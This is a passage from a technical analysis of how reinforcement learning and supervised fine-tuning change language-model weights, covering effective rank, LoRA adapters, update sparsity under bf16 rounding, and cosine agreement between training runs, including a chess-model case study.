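The same model predicts that the adapter's directions should turn faster under mean subtraction. Errors shared by a pair make successive updates point in similar directions, which keeps the adapter's directions stable. Subtraction removes most of this effect, so chance differences between the sampled pairs have more influence on the directions. In the transformer experiments, the directions did turn faster under GRPO than under SFT at small learning rates, and the gap narrowed at larger ones. The model also predicts that a lower learning rate works better with subtraction, because the shared errors it removes are those that give the most progress per training step. That fits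 the common practice of using smaller learning rates for RL.

The results of Kazakov and Javat fit this account in one respect. The effective rank fell as batch size increased at all three LoRA ranks, and a larger batch should concentrate the energy in fewer directions because it averages out some of the gradient noise. However, the runs with larger batches also took fewer steps, which could also explain the drop.

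The proof relies on strong simplifications:

- The model is a single quadratic function, with no layers, attention or text.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution, and each group has two members.
- Training minimizes the error against a teacher's answers on a fixed dataset. It involves no rewards, no clipping and no answers that the model samples for itself.
- The optimizer is plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used Adam.
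- The teacher must be extremely close to the starting weights. At rank 16, with the cube of the rank as the number of irrelevant directions, the bound in the proof puts the size of the difference below 10⁻¹⁴.

The theorem also predicts only whether the effective rank rises or falls, and the predicted change can be a vanishing fraction of the adapter's rank. The theorem's higher learning rate has an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't explain why SFT's effective rank fell again at 5 × 10⁻³. It offers a plausible mechanism for the experimental results, but the evidence that mean subtraction matters in real models comes from the comparison of training methods.

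### Exact rank and effective rank

Results from full-parameter RL seem to contradict this. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that the weight differences had an average rank above 99% of the maximum.

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, however small. The matrix [ 5 5 ; 5 5 ] has rank 1. If a rounding error changes one of its entries to 5.01, the rank becomes 2. But the new direction has less than a millionth of the energy, and the effective rank stays close to 1.

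A large matrix can have full rank even when one direction holds almost all of its energy. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 weight difference has 99% of its energy in one direction, and the other 4,095 directions share the remaining 1% equally. Its exact rank is 4,096, the maximum, but its participation ratio is only 1.02, and the entropy formula gives 1.15.

A LoRA adapter can't produce such a tail of weak directions, because its rank has a fixed limit. In full-parameter training, only the size of the matrix limits the rank, and thousands of tokens with slightly different inputs contribute to the change. Full exact rank is therefore unsurprising, but the energy can still be unevenly spread across directions. Kazakov and Javat's full-parameter run could have used thousands of directions in each matrix, yet its effective rank was much lower than that of their DoRA and QuanTA adapters.

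### One direction in full-parameter RL

The weak directions have low energy but could still matter for the model's behaviour. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* by discarding them. For models trained with full-parameter RL, they computed the singular value decomposition of every weight difference and kept only the top direction. They then scaled this direction up to match the norm of the full difference and added it to the base model.

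Models that kept only one direction of the change in each matrix reached on average 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. Cai and colleagues report this average across 13 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and 10 training algorithms, though their abstract counts 8 models and 7 algorithms. With GRPO and two related RL methods, the single direction sometimes did better than the full change. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more directions.

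The 99.17% figure is the reconstructed model's accuracy divided by the trained model's accuracy. It includes accuracy the base model already had, so it overstates the share of the improvement that one direction recovers. If the base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, a reconstruction with no improvement would still reach 75% on this measure. A ratio of 99.17% would correspond to a score of 79.3%, or about 97% of the gain.

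Rescaling the top direction to match the norm of the full weight change also amplifies it. If the direction has a quarter of the energy, it has half of the norm, so the rescaling doubles it. Cai and colleagues also varied the size of the added direction. Accuracy rose quickly with size and peaked at about 0.7 times the full norm, which in this example would still be 1.4 times the direction's original size. The result therefore shows that one direction per matrix is enough when suitably amplified, but not that it produces nearly all of the accuracy gain at the size training gave it.

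Cai and colleagues also tested single directions other than the top one. Several strong directions improved reasoning substantially by themselves, and accuracy declined gradually as the singular value got smaller. "One direction" also means one for each weight matrix, so a model the size of the chess model would have 280 across its adapted matrices.

Part of the difference between RL and SFT may come from the size of the updates. SFT and distillation updates had norms 10 to 100 times larger than RL updates. Liu and colleagues found that SFT's effective rank depends on the learning rate, so comparing the methods at one setting each doesn't show how much of the difference is due to RL itself.

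Cai and colleagues also found that the top direction changes steadily during training. A statistical fit of its position to the model's accuracy explained on average 91% of the variation between checkpoints (R² = 0.914). The researchers used this pattern to predict a final set of single directions from the first 40% of a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B. With the predicted directions, the model averaged 49.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.3% at the 40% checkpoint and 51.5% after full training.

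This steady movement and the fast turning that Liu and colleagues observed under GRPO can both hold if the strong direction is stable and the weak ones turn. Their measure of overlap gives each of the adapter's 16 directions the same weight, regardless of its energy. If the top direction stayed fixed and the other 15 turned completely away, the overlap would drop to 1/16, or about 6%, even if the fixed direction had 90% of the energy.

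The chess adapter would suit the same kind of test, because the top direction in its largest slots would need little amplification to match the full norm. The factor would be only 1/√0.892 = 1.06 in layer 19's down_proj and at most 1.17 in the nine gate_proj slots. It would be at least 1.7 in the slot with an effective rank of 8.2, where the top direction has at most 35% of the energy.

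## Whether only a few individual weights change

Update sparsity is the fraction of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. Researchers use it to measure how many individual weights changed, which the effective rank doesn't show. Update sparsity is often high after full-parameter RL. Perhaps RL needs only a small part of the network, or perhaps nearly every weight changed, but most of them by too little to show in the saved checkpoint.

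### Counts from released models

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after full-parameter RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, still had 86% of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also count as RL several methods, including DPO, that learn from better and worse answers collected beforehand instead of sampling new ones.

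They treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A tighter tolerance lowers some of the counts considerably.

| Model | Method | Unchanged at 0.00001 | Unchanged at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
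| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

In the DPO and PRIME models examined by layer, nearly every layer and matrix had a similar fraction of unchanged weights, so the high sparsity of the RL updates didn't come from leaving whole layers unchanged. The normalization parameters were the exception, since they hardly changed.

The weight differences were sparse but had nearly full rank. This can easily happen if the nonzero entries are scattered, which rounding can cause.

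Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training the changed weights alone is enough. After a normal run, they returned to the starting model and trained it again on the same data, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The second model did at least as well as the first. With PRIME, it solved 72.2% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the first, a difference within the sampling error for a test of that size.

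The two models also ended with the same values for 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. Most of these matches are automatic, though, because the frozen weights have their starting values in both models. If the first runs left about 81% and 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the released DPO and PRIME models, only about 68% and 59% of the retrained weights reached the same values as in the first runs.

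All the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is a weak test. The learning rate was 0.0000005, so Adam would need around 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move a weight by 0.0001. Even the starting model might match the trained one almost as well.

### How 16-bit storage hides small changes

With 7 mantissa bits, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. For weights between 1/64 and 1/32 (0.0156 and 0.0313), the spacing is 1/64 divided by 128, or about 0.00012. A stored weight near 0.02 changes only if an update moves it by more than half that distance, 0.00006. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, which is often around 0.000001 in RL runs. A single step of that size leaves the stored weight unchanged.

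Common RL software therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. The optimizer adds its steps to this copy, so small steps can add up, and the software rounds the copy to bf16 whenever the model runs. About 61 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction would take a weight near 0.02 from its bf16 value to the nearest rounding boundary. If every step had a random direction, reaching the boundary would typically take about 61², or 3,700, steps.

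According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), a single update must exceed roughly |w|/256 to change a weight w in bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003. At that rate, a typical step can change only weights smaller than 256 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.0008, and most weights in a language model are larger. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

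The dense gradients are evidence against part of the original interpretation. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded from 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run that about 72% of the weights were never updated. But the checkpoints contained only bf16 values, in which a weight that had no gradient looks the same as one that moved too little to change its rounded value.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights changed in the 32-bit and bf16 copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They did this in five RL setups, each time the training program sent an update to the program that generates answers. On average, more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights had changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights. For the GRPO run, they also counted changes in two other formats.

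| Format | Mantissa bits | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The 99% figures describe single updates, so they aren't comparable with the 68.5% to 96.0% for whole RL stages. If a different 1% of the weights changed at every step, all of them could have changed after 100 steps. The actual total grows more slowly because many weights change more than once. By the tenth update, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update.

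Rounding may also explain why the normalization parameters hardly changed. These parameters are usually larger than other weights, often close to 1, where neighbouring bf16 values are much further apart. A change just large enough to show in a weight of 0.001 would be rounded away in a parameter near 1.

### Two counts for Qwen3-14B

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so for bf16 weights this is the same as checking whether the stored values are identical.

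Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so with a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. This is why several fractions in the first table are lower at the tighter tolerance.

With the relative tolerance, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but its lowest figure is much lower than before. The 36% figure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had more than 3,000 steps of RL. For two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, the figures are 68.3% after RL and 18.8% after SFT.

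Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, describe the result differently, writing that SFT and RL changed a comparable proportion of their models' parameters. Their models also include SFT and GRPO versions of Qwen3-14B-Base. These may well be the same checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues took from a study led by Maggie Huan, a co-author of Bai's paper.

The two results could differ because they use different rules for counting changed weights. Suppose a weight of 0.02 moves by 0.00001. An exact comparison of 32-bit files counts it as changed, but the relative rule doesn't, because it allows a difference of 0.00002 for a weight of that size. Under exact comparison, nearly all the weights could count as changed after both SFT and RL, even though the relative rule gives 81% for SFT and only 32% for RL. Checking the files' number format and applying both rules to them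 would show whether this explains the difference.

### What rounding leaves unexplained

Rounding determines how large a change must be to become visible, but it doesn't explain why so many changes stay below that size during a long run. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 8,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.008, or about 65 bf16 values for a weight near 0.02. Even steps in random directions would typically move it by 0.00009, enough to cross a rounding boundary. Yet 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged, so most of its updates must have been very small or have cancelled one another out.

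RL's low learning rates partly explain the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. RL generally uses lower rates than SFT because larger ones make it unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005.

The training data may matter too. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate correct answers it had written itself, 91% of the weights did not change. In models trained with DPO on text unlike their own, only about 7% were unchanged. They conclude that RL changes few weights because it mostly trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Some of these comparisons rely on public checkpoints, so differences in learning rate and training length could also contribute. In a GRPO test, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model lowered the share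 of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation in three parts, which they call gates:

1. Each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, because the model learns from its own answers. Clipping keeps the change small even without a penalty term.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update towards directions that have little effect on the outputs.
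3. Finally, bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

The first part leads to a limit on the size of a weight change. If K is the largest allowed change in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and μ is the curvature, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the weights, then for small steps

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

If the curvature is 100 times lower in one direction than in another, the update can go 10 times as far in that direction for the same change in the outputs. The limit allows this longer move but doesn't show that the gradient of the reward points that way, so the second part needs separate evidence.

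### Whether RL avoids the strongest directions

Measuring the curvature of a large model directly takes too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used a substitute. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damages a model's reasoning. The weights that changed during RL included fewer principal weights than a random selection would, and more weights of small magnitude.

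Rounding could produce the same pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger changes to reach the next bf16 value. A net change of 0.00002 is enough to alter a stored weight of 0.002, but a weight of 0.2 would need about 0.0005. Zhu and colleagues found even less overlap with principal weights after excluding small weights. They take this as further evidence that updates avoid principal weights, but excluding small weights also removes the weights whose changes are easiest to see. Counting changes in the 32-bit copies, or measuring their size there, would distinguish the two explanations.

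The same problem affects an experiment on training only some of the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 320 steps, training only the principal half gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all the weights. The principal half may have learned more slowly because its updates mattered less, as the theory predicts, or because rounding removed more of them from the weights used to run the model.

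To test whether the pretrained structure determines where changes appear, Zhu and colleagues rearranged two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computes. They rotated the value and output matrices in ways that cancel out, and in one of the layers they also reordered the attention heads. They compared the positions that changed during RL with those that changed in a run on the unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance level in the rearranged layers and stayed high in the others. This shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but not that curvature is the reason, because rotating a matrix also changes which entries are large enough for rounding to hide their updates.

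Comparisons of whole matrices are less sensitive to rounding. In three models, Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely altered the largest singular values of the pretrained matrices and rotated their main singular directions only slightly. SFT altered both much more, but it usually makes larger weight changes, and a larger change disturbs a matrix more even if its direction is random.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, a follow-up by the same lead author, allowed for this. If σᵢ is a singular value of the original matrix, with output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ, a small weight change shifts it by approximately

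uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

A gate_proj matrix in Qwen3-14B has 89.1 million entries but only 5,120 singular values, so nearly all small changes rotate the singular directions and barely change the singular values. For a random ΔW, the shifts in the singular values have a combined norm of about 1/√n times the norm of ΔW, where n is the longer side of the matrix. In Qwen3-4B, the expected ratio is 1.0% to 2.0%, depending on the projection. During an ordinary RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured ratio averaged about 1.6%.

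In a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RL updates, the energy of these singular-value shifts, averaged within each matrix type, was 1.02 to 1.35 times the random level. In the preceding SFT stage, it was 89 to 1,364 times that level. RL therefore preserved the singular values no better than a random change of the same size would have, and the unusual result is SFT's large effect on them.

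The *ISO* experiments also tested whether the small shifts in singular values matter. Restoring the original singular values in the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, while keeping its new singular directions, preserved most of its improvement. This isn't surprising, since the shifts had about 3% of the whole change's norm, or about 0.1% of its energy. A stronger test kept the singular values fixed throughout training. Qwen3-4B-Base then needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary AdamW reached after 400, and by update 400 it was 2.2 points ahead. RL can therefore improve a model without changing its singular values, although this doesn't establish that ordinary RL avoids the strongest directions.

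### Merging a LoRA change into 16-bit weights

RL can also work when it changes nearly every weight. *The Path Not Taken* cites a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which even rank-1 LoRA matched full-parameter RL. LoRA updates are dense, so such a run changes almost every entry of the effective weight matrix. The same paper cites a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which storing weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity in the weight changes but didn't improve task performance.

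The changes in the chess model are dense but tiny. The largest gate_proj change in Kshirsagar's adapter, in layer 28, has a norm of 0.0410 spread over 89.1 million entries. The typical change per entry is

0.0410 / √89,100,000 ≈ 0.0000043

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are 28 times as far apart as this.

Suppose someone adds this RL change to weights stored in bf16 and saves the sum in bf16. A typical entry of the change is large enough to alter only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 8% of them are that small. Rounding would erase the change to almost all the others.

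Merging the Stage-2 and Rung-3 adapters separately into the same base would instead make a dense change look sparse to an analyst with only the merged files. Both adapters include the earlier training, so the merged weights lie at arbitrary points between bf16 values before rounding. For weights near 0.02, a change of 0.0000043 crosses a rounding boundary in about 1 case in 28, so roughly 96% of these weights would be identical in the two saved models. The rest would differ by at least 0.00012.

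The measured energy would also be wrong. If 1 in 28 weights changes by 28 times the true amount, the average change is right but the energy is 28 times too large, so most of it would be rounding noise. However, this noise would be spread over thousands of singular directions. If all the weights were near 0.02, no noise direction would be likely to have a singular value above about 0.01, while the top direction of the true change in layer 28 has a singular value of 0.035. The SVD of the merged difference might therefore still recover that direction.

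## Whether separate RL runs change the same places

A pattern in one run's weight difference is more informative if a second run reproduces it. Two runs may agree on which slots change most, on which individual weights change, or on the direction in which those weights move, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee the others. Take these two weight differences:

[ 3 0 ; 4 5 ] and [ 3 0 ; 4 −5 ]

Both have an energy of 50 and change the same three weights by the same amounts, but the lower right weight goes up in one and down in the other.

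Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point the same way:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (sum of the entries of ΔW₁ ⊙ ΔW₂) / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖)

The cosine is 1 for changes in the same direction, −1 for opposite changes and near 0 for unrelated ones, regardless of their sizes. In the example, the sum is 9 + 0 + 16 − 25 = 0, so the cosine is 0 even though the two changes are in exactly the same places. The square of the cosine is the share of one change's energy that lies along the other. For a whole adapter, the sum and the norms each include all the slots.

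### The two chess runs

Kshirsagar compared two RL stages: Stage-2 to Rung-3, in which the model used latent thoughts, and SFT to Rung-1, in which it reasoned in words. Both changed much the same layers. Layers 19 and 38 had the two largest total weight changes in both runs, and the totals across all 40 layers had a correlation of 0.91. Without shares by projection for Rung-1, it isn't clear whether the agreement extends to individual projections within layers.

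The directions of the two changes, however, barely overlap. The cosine between the whole-adapter changes is 0.034, so only about 0.1% of the energy of one lies along the other. In individual slots, the cosine ranges from −0.205 to 0.240.

| Layers | Average layer total, Rung-3 | Average layer total, Rung-1 | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| 10–19 | 0.087 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
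| 20–26 | 0.099 | 0.220 | 0.082 |
| 27–39 | 0.109 | 0.226 | −0.011 |

The average cosine is 0.052 over the first 27 layers and −0.011 over the last 13. The drop is abrupt, from 0.096 at layer 26, the highest value of any layer, to −0.008 at layer 27. Among the projections, q_proj has the highest average (0.047) and o_proj the lowest (0.012), with gate_proj at 0.040.

Kshirsagar takes the small positive cosine as a sign that part of the change is a generic result of the reward, which both runs shared. He suggests that the runs diverge in the last third of the layers because these are closest to the choice of move.

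### How much agreement chance would produce

If both changes have rank 1, with output directions u₁ and u₂ and input directions v₁ and v₂, the cosine is a simple product:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (u₁ᵀu₂)(v₁ᵀv₂)

Two random unit vectors with 5,120 entries have a typical dot product of 1/√5120, or about 0.014. Two unrelated rank-1 changes to a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix therefore have a typical cosine of 0.014² ≈ 0.0002, and so do randomly oriented changes of higher rank. A cosine of 0.034 is about 170 times as large.

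But the chess runs are related, because both adapters descend from the same SFT adapter. If both runs had kept its A matrix and changed only B, all the input directions would lie in the same 16-dimensional space, where a typical dot product is 1/√16 = 0.25. The typical cosine would then be 0.25 × 0.014 ≈ 0.0035, only a tenth of the measured value.

The cosines for single slots suggest that even 0.0035 is too low an estimate of the chance level, because chance at that level would almost never produce a value of −0.205. Real weight changes favour a few directions, which makes accidental agreement and disagreement larger. If both changes were confined to the same 16 input and 16 output directions, the typical cosine would be 1/16 ≈ 0.06, and a few values near ±0.2 among 280 slots would be unsurprising.

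The average is better evidence than any single slot, because chance agreement is as often negative as positive and mostly cancels out. If chance values were typically 0.06 in size and the 280 slots were independent, the average would usually be within about 0.004 of zero, but it is 0.031. The average is also positive in each of the first 27 layers. The slots aren't independent, since neighbouring layers receive nearly the same hidden state, so the margin of error is wider than 0.004. Still, it's hard to attribute the whole effect to chance.

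*GRRR* (2026) compares the weight changes from SFT with those from the RL stage that followed it. They were almost orthogonal (a cosine near 0) or pointed slightly against each other, though the cosine differed significantly from chance in 9 of the 12 transitions. When SFT and RL were run separately from the same base model, their updates were considerably more alike. Perhaps in sequential training the earlier stage has already made some of the changes that the later one would otherwise make. In the chess study, Stage-2's imitation training had already removed some of the false checkmates, so Rung-3 had less to correct than Rung-1.

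### Two seeds, one solution

It's also unclear how high the cosine would be between two runs of the same recipe. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this for LoRA in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with different random seeds. Their adapters had rank 32 and covered only the attention projections.

Two runs with the same loss but different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest learning rate, which was 100 times the lowest. Changing the loss mattered much less. Plain SFT and a version that kept only correct answers had a cosine of 0.996 with the same seed.

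The cosines are low almost entirely because the input directions differ. Across seeds, the strongest output directions had a similarity of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a similarity of only 0.07. The cosine between two rank-1 changes is the product of these two similarities, 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.07, which matches the measured value.

The cause is LoRA's random A. Early in training B is small, so the change can read the hidden state only through the rows of A, and each seed draws different rows. Suppose that full-parameter training would make a change G. An adapter that keeps its starting A can make only the part of G that lies in the space of A's rows. For two independent random A matrices, the cosine between those parts is about

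r / d_in

where d_in is the number of inputs. With rank 32 and 2,560 inputs, as for q_proj in this model, that is 0.0125. Two runs could therefore learn exactly the same thing and still look almost unrelated. The measured cosines are higher, probably because training moves A too, and it moves A further at higher learning rates.

Nikolich and colleagues also mixed the two seeds' weight changes in varying proportions, and the loss hardly rose at the midpoint. If the two runs had found incompatible solutions, the loss would usually show a clear peak there.

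Liu and colleagues found a related asymmetry within single runs. The output directions turned more during training when A started random and B at zero, and the input directions turned more when the initialization was reversed. Starting a matrix at random seems to limit how far the directions on its side turn.

Nikolich and colleagues plot seed results only for SFT, and they trained online GRPO (the ordinary kind, with freshly sampled answers) with only one seed. They compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same base model. The cosine between the two weight changes was −0.16, so even closely related RL methods can produce changes that point slightly against each other. But neither run had much room to improve, since the base model already solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems. The trained models solved 93.7% and 93.3%, so the comparison could largely be measuring drift.

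Random A matrices are a less likely explanation for the low cosine in the chess study, because both runs inherited A from the SFT adapter. If Stage-2's imitation training left A mostly unchanged, two RL stages that pushed the weights in the same direction could have reached a cosine close to 1. Kshirsagar saved the singular vectors of every slot for Rung-3. Computing them for Rung-1 and comparing the output and input directions separately would show which differ, without any new training.

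### What the chess runs might share besides the reward

The two chess runs used the same pool of positions as well as the same reward, and their answers had largely the same headings. The shared data and format could therefore also have moved the weights in a common direction.

The inherited factors are another possible explanation. Because both runs start with the same A, changes to B act through the same 16 input directions in both. Likewise, changes to A act through the same output directions because both runs start with the same B. This could make a weak common influence more visible than it would be with fresh adapters. A shared A wouldn't make the cosines positive by itself, because unrelated changes to B would have random signs. The inherited factors could also explain why the same layers changed most, if the SFT adapter had larger factors in those layers.

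Weight decay would also push both runs the same way, because it shrinks every trained number slightly at each step and both runs started from the same adapter. Kshirsagar doesn't state a weight decay setting, but the learning rates were too low for it to matter. Even with a fairly strong decay of 0.1, the product BA would shrink by at most 0.006% in Rung-3 and 0.05% in Rung-1. For weight decay to produce a cosine of 0.034, the starting adapter would need a norm of several hundred, more than a thousand times that of Rung-3's whole RL change.

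Several further runs would help to separate the remaining explanations:

- Repeating Rung-3 with another seed would show how high the cosine gets for one recipe. If the repeat reached only 0.05, then 0.034 would be a lot; if it reached 0.8, the two chess runs would have very little in common.
- Training from Stage-2 with random rewards would show how much agreement remains without a useful reward. A cosine with Rung-1 that stayed near 0.03 would count against Kshirsagar's interpretation.
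- Rewarding something unrelated to chess, such as short answers, on the same positions would test whether the data and format are responsible.
- Merging each starting adapter into the base weights and training fresh adapters would remove the inherited factors. Both fresh adapters should start with the same random A, or the seed effect would hide most of the agreement.

### RL on different tasks

When the tasks differ too, RL changes may have almost nothing in common. Liu and colleagues cite *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), for this. (Its lead author is Kejian Zhu, not the Hanqing Zhu of *The Path Not Taken*.) Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA on mathematics, science, logic and programming, with separate SFT and GRPO runs for each task.

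The GRPO weight changes for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of around 0.00001. For SFT, the cosines ranged in absolute value from about 0.1 to almost 1, and some were negative. When models were trained on the four tasks one after another, accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 31% to 43% with RL and fell to 9% with SFT.

Their explanation starts from the same cancellation that Liu and colleagues use to explain effective rank: subtracting the group mean removes whatever part of the gradient all the answers to a prompt share. Say that each answer's contribution has three components, the first for something common to every task, such as the answer format:

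| Task | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | (10, 1, 0) | (10, −1, 0) |
| logic | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, −1) |

SFT on the better answers pushes the weights along (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. GRPO with advantages of +1 and −1 pushes them along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

The difference in update size complicates the comparison, since the average norm was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. If each run drew its own random A, the small RL updates would have left A close to its starting value, and the seed effect would have made any agreement between tasks look much smaller. With rank 16 and 1,536 inputs, r/d_in is about 0.01, so a true cosine of 0.1 would appear as 0.001. That is still a hundred times the reported average, so random A matrices can't easily account for the whole result. A fairer comparison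 would stop the SFT runs at the same norm as the RL runs and start every run from the same A.

Two weight changes can interfere even if their cosine is zero. Two rank-1 changes with the same input direction and perpendicular output directions are orthogonal, but every input that triggers one also triggers the other. The smaller size of RL's updates could alone explain much of why RL damaged other tasks less.

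### Overlap between the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether separate full-parameter runs change the same individual weights. They took the weights that changed in one run and calculated what fraction also changed in a second run. If the runs overlapped only by chance, this would equal the fraction of all weights that changed in the second run.

Each cell in the table shows the first run's figure, then the second's. The last column shows the calculated result of rounding alone.

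| What differed | Weights changed | Measured overlap | Chance | Rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 63%, 63% |
| Training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 33%, 83% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 75%, 42% |

The runs that differed only in seed or data used DPO, and the last comparison was between a DPO model and a PRIME model. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that is at least partly the same across training conditions.

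The chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding to bf16 makes small weights more likely to show a change. If half the weights are small and visibly change in 65% of runs, while the other half are large and do so in 8%, each run changes 36.5% of all weights. The chance that a given weight changes in two independent runs is (0.65² + 0.08²)/2, or 21.4%, so the overlap is 21.4/36.5 ≈ 59%. This is close to the overlap Mukherjee and colleagues measured for two seeds, even though the updates in this example are independent.

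The last column of the table uses a more realistic version, in which the weights and the updates both follow normal distributions and the two runs' updates are independent. It predicts more overlap than was measured in all three comparisons. One reason may be that it leaves out the measurement's tolerance of 0.00001, which hides some changes in the smallest weights. The model is crude, but it shows that the overlap doesn't require a special subnetwork, because the smallest weights would show up as changed in every run whatever the training data or algorithm.

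Comparing only weights of nearly equal size, or using the optimizer's 32-bit copies, would remove most of this effect. Any remaining overlap above chance would be much better evidence that separate RL runs change the same weights.

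## Whether the largest changes produce the new behaviour

Even if two RL runs change the same layers and projections, those changes may not produce the new behaviour. Energy measures how far the weights moved, but the model's answers depend on what the changed weights do to the inputs that reach them. Testing whether the changes produce the behaviour requires altering the model and running it again.

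### Why a small change can matter more than a large one

A weight difference affects a slot's output only through the product ΔW x, where x is the slot's input. Take a change P with an energy of 25 and a change Q with an energy of 1:

P = [ 5 0 ; 0 0 ] and Q = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ]

Suppose nearly every token has the input x = (0, 10). Then

P x = (0, 0)

Q x = (10, 0)

P doesn't change the output on these tokens, while Q shifts it on every one. On a rare token with the input (2, 10), both P and Q shift the output by 10. If one token in a thousand is like this, the average squared shift is 0.1 for P and 100 for Q, although P has 25 times Q's energy.

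For a single direction σ u vᵀ, the average squared shift is σ² times the average of (vᵀx)². Energy depends only on σ², so it ranks directions correctly only if the inputs are equally strong along all of them. Real inputs are stronger along some directions than others. The chess model's latent thoughts are an extreme case, because they are almost the same vector for every board.

The average shift doesn't measure importance either. A large shift may have no effect on later layers, and the answer may depend on a rare token that contributes little to the average. Stage-2 produced false checkmate claims on only 19 of 100 positions, so a change could remove all of them without affecting most answers.

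The same change to gate_proj also has a much larger effect where a gate is open than where it is nearly closed. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) concludes that a low-rank approximation of a target change to this matrix can be close to the target in weight space and still open different gates. The few percent of energy outside the top two directions of the chess model's largest gate_proj changes could therefore include a direction that opens an important gate.

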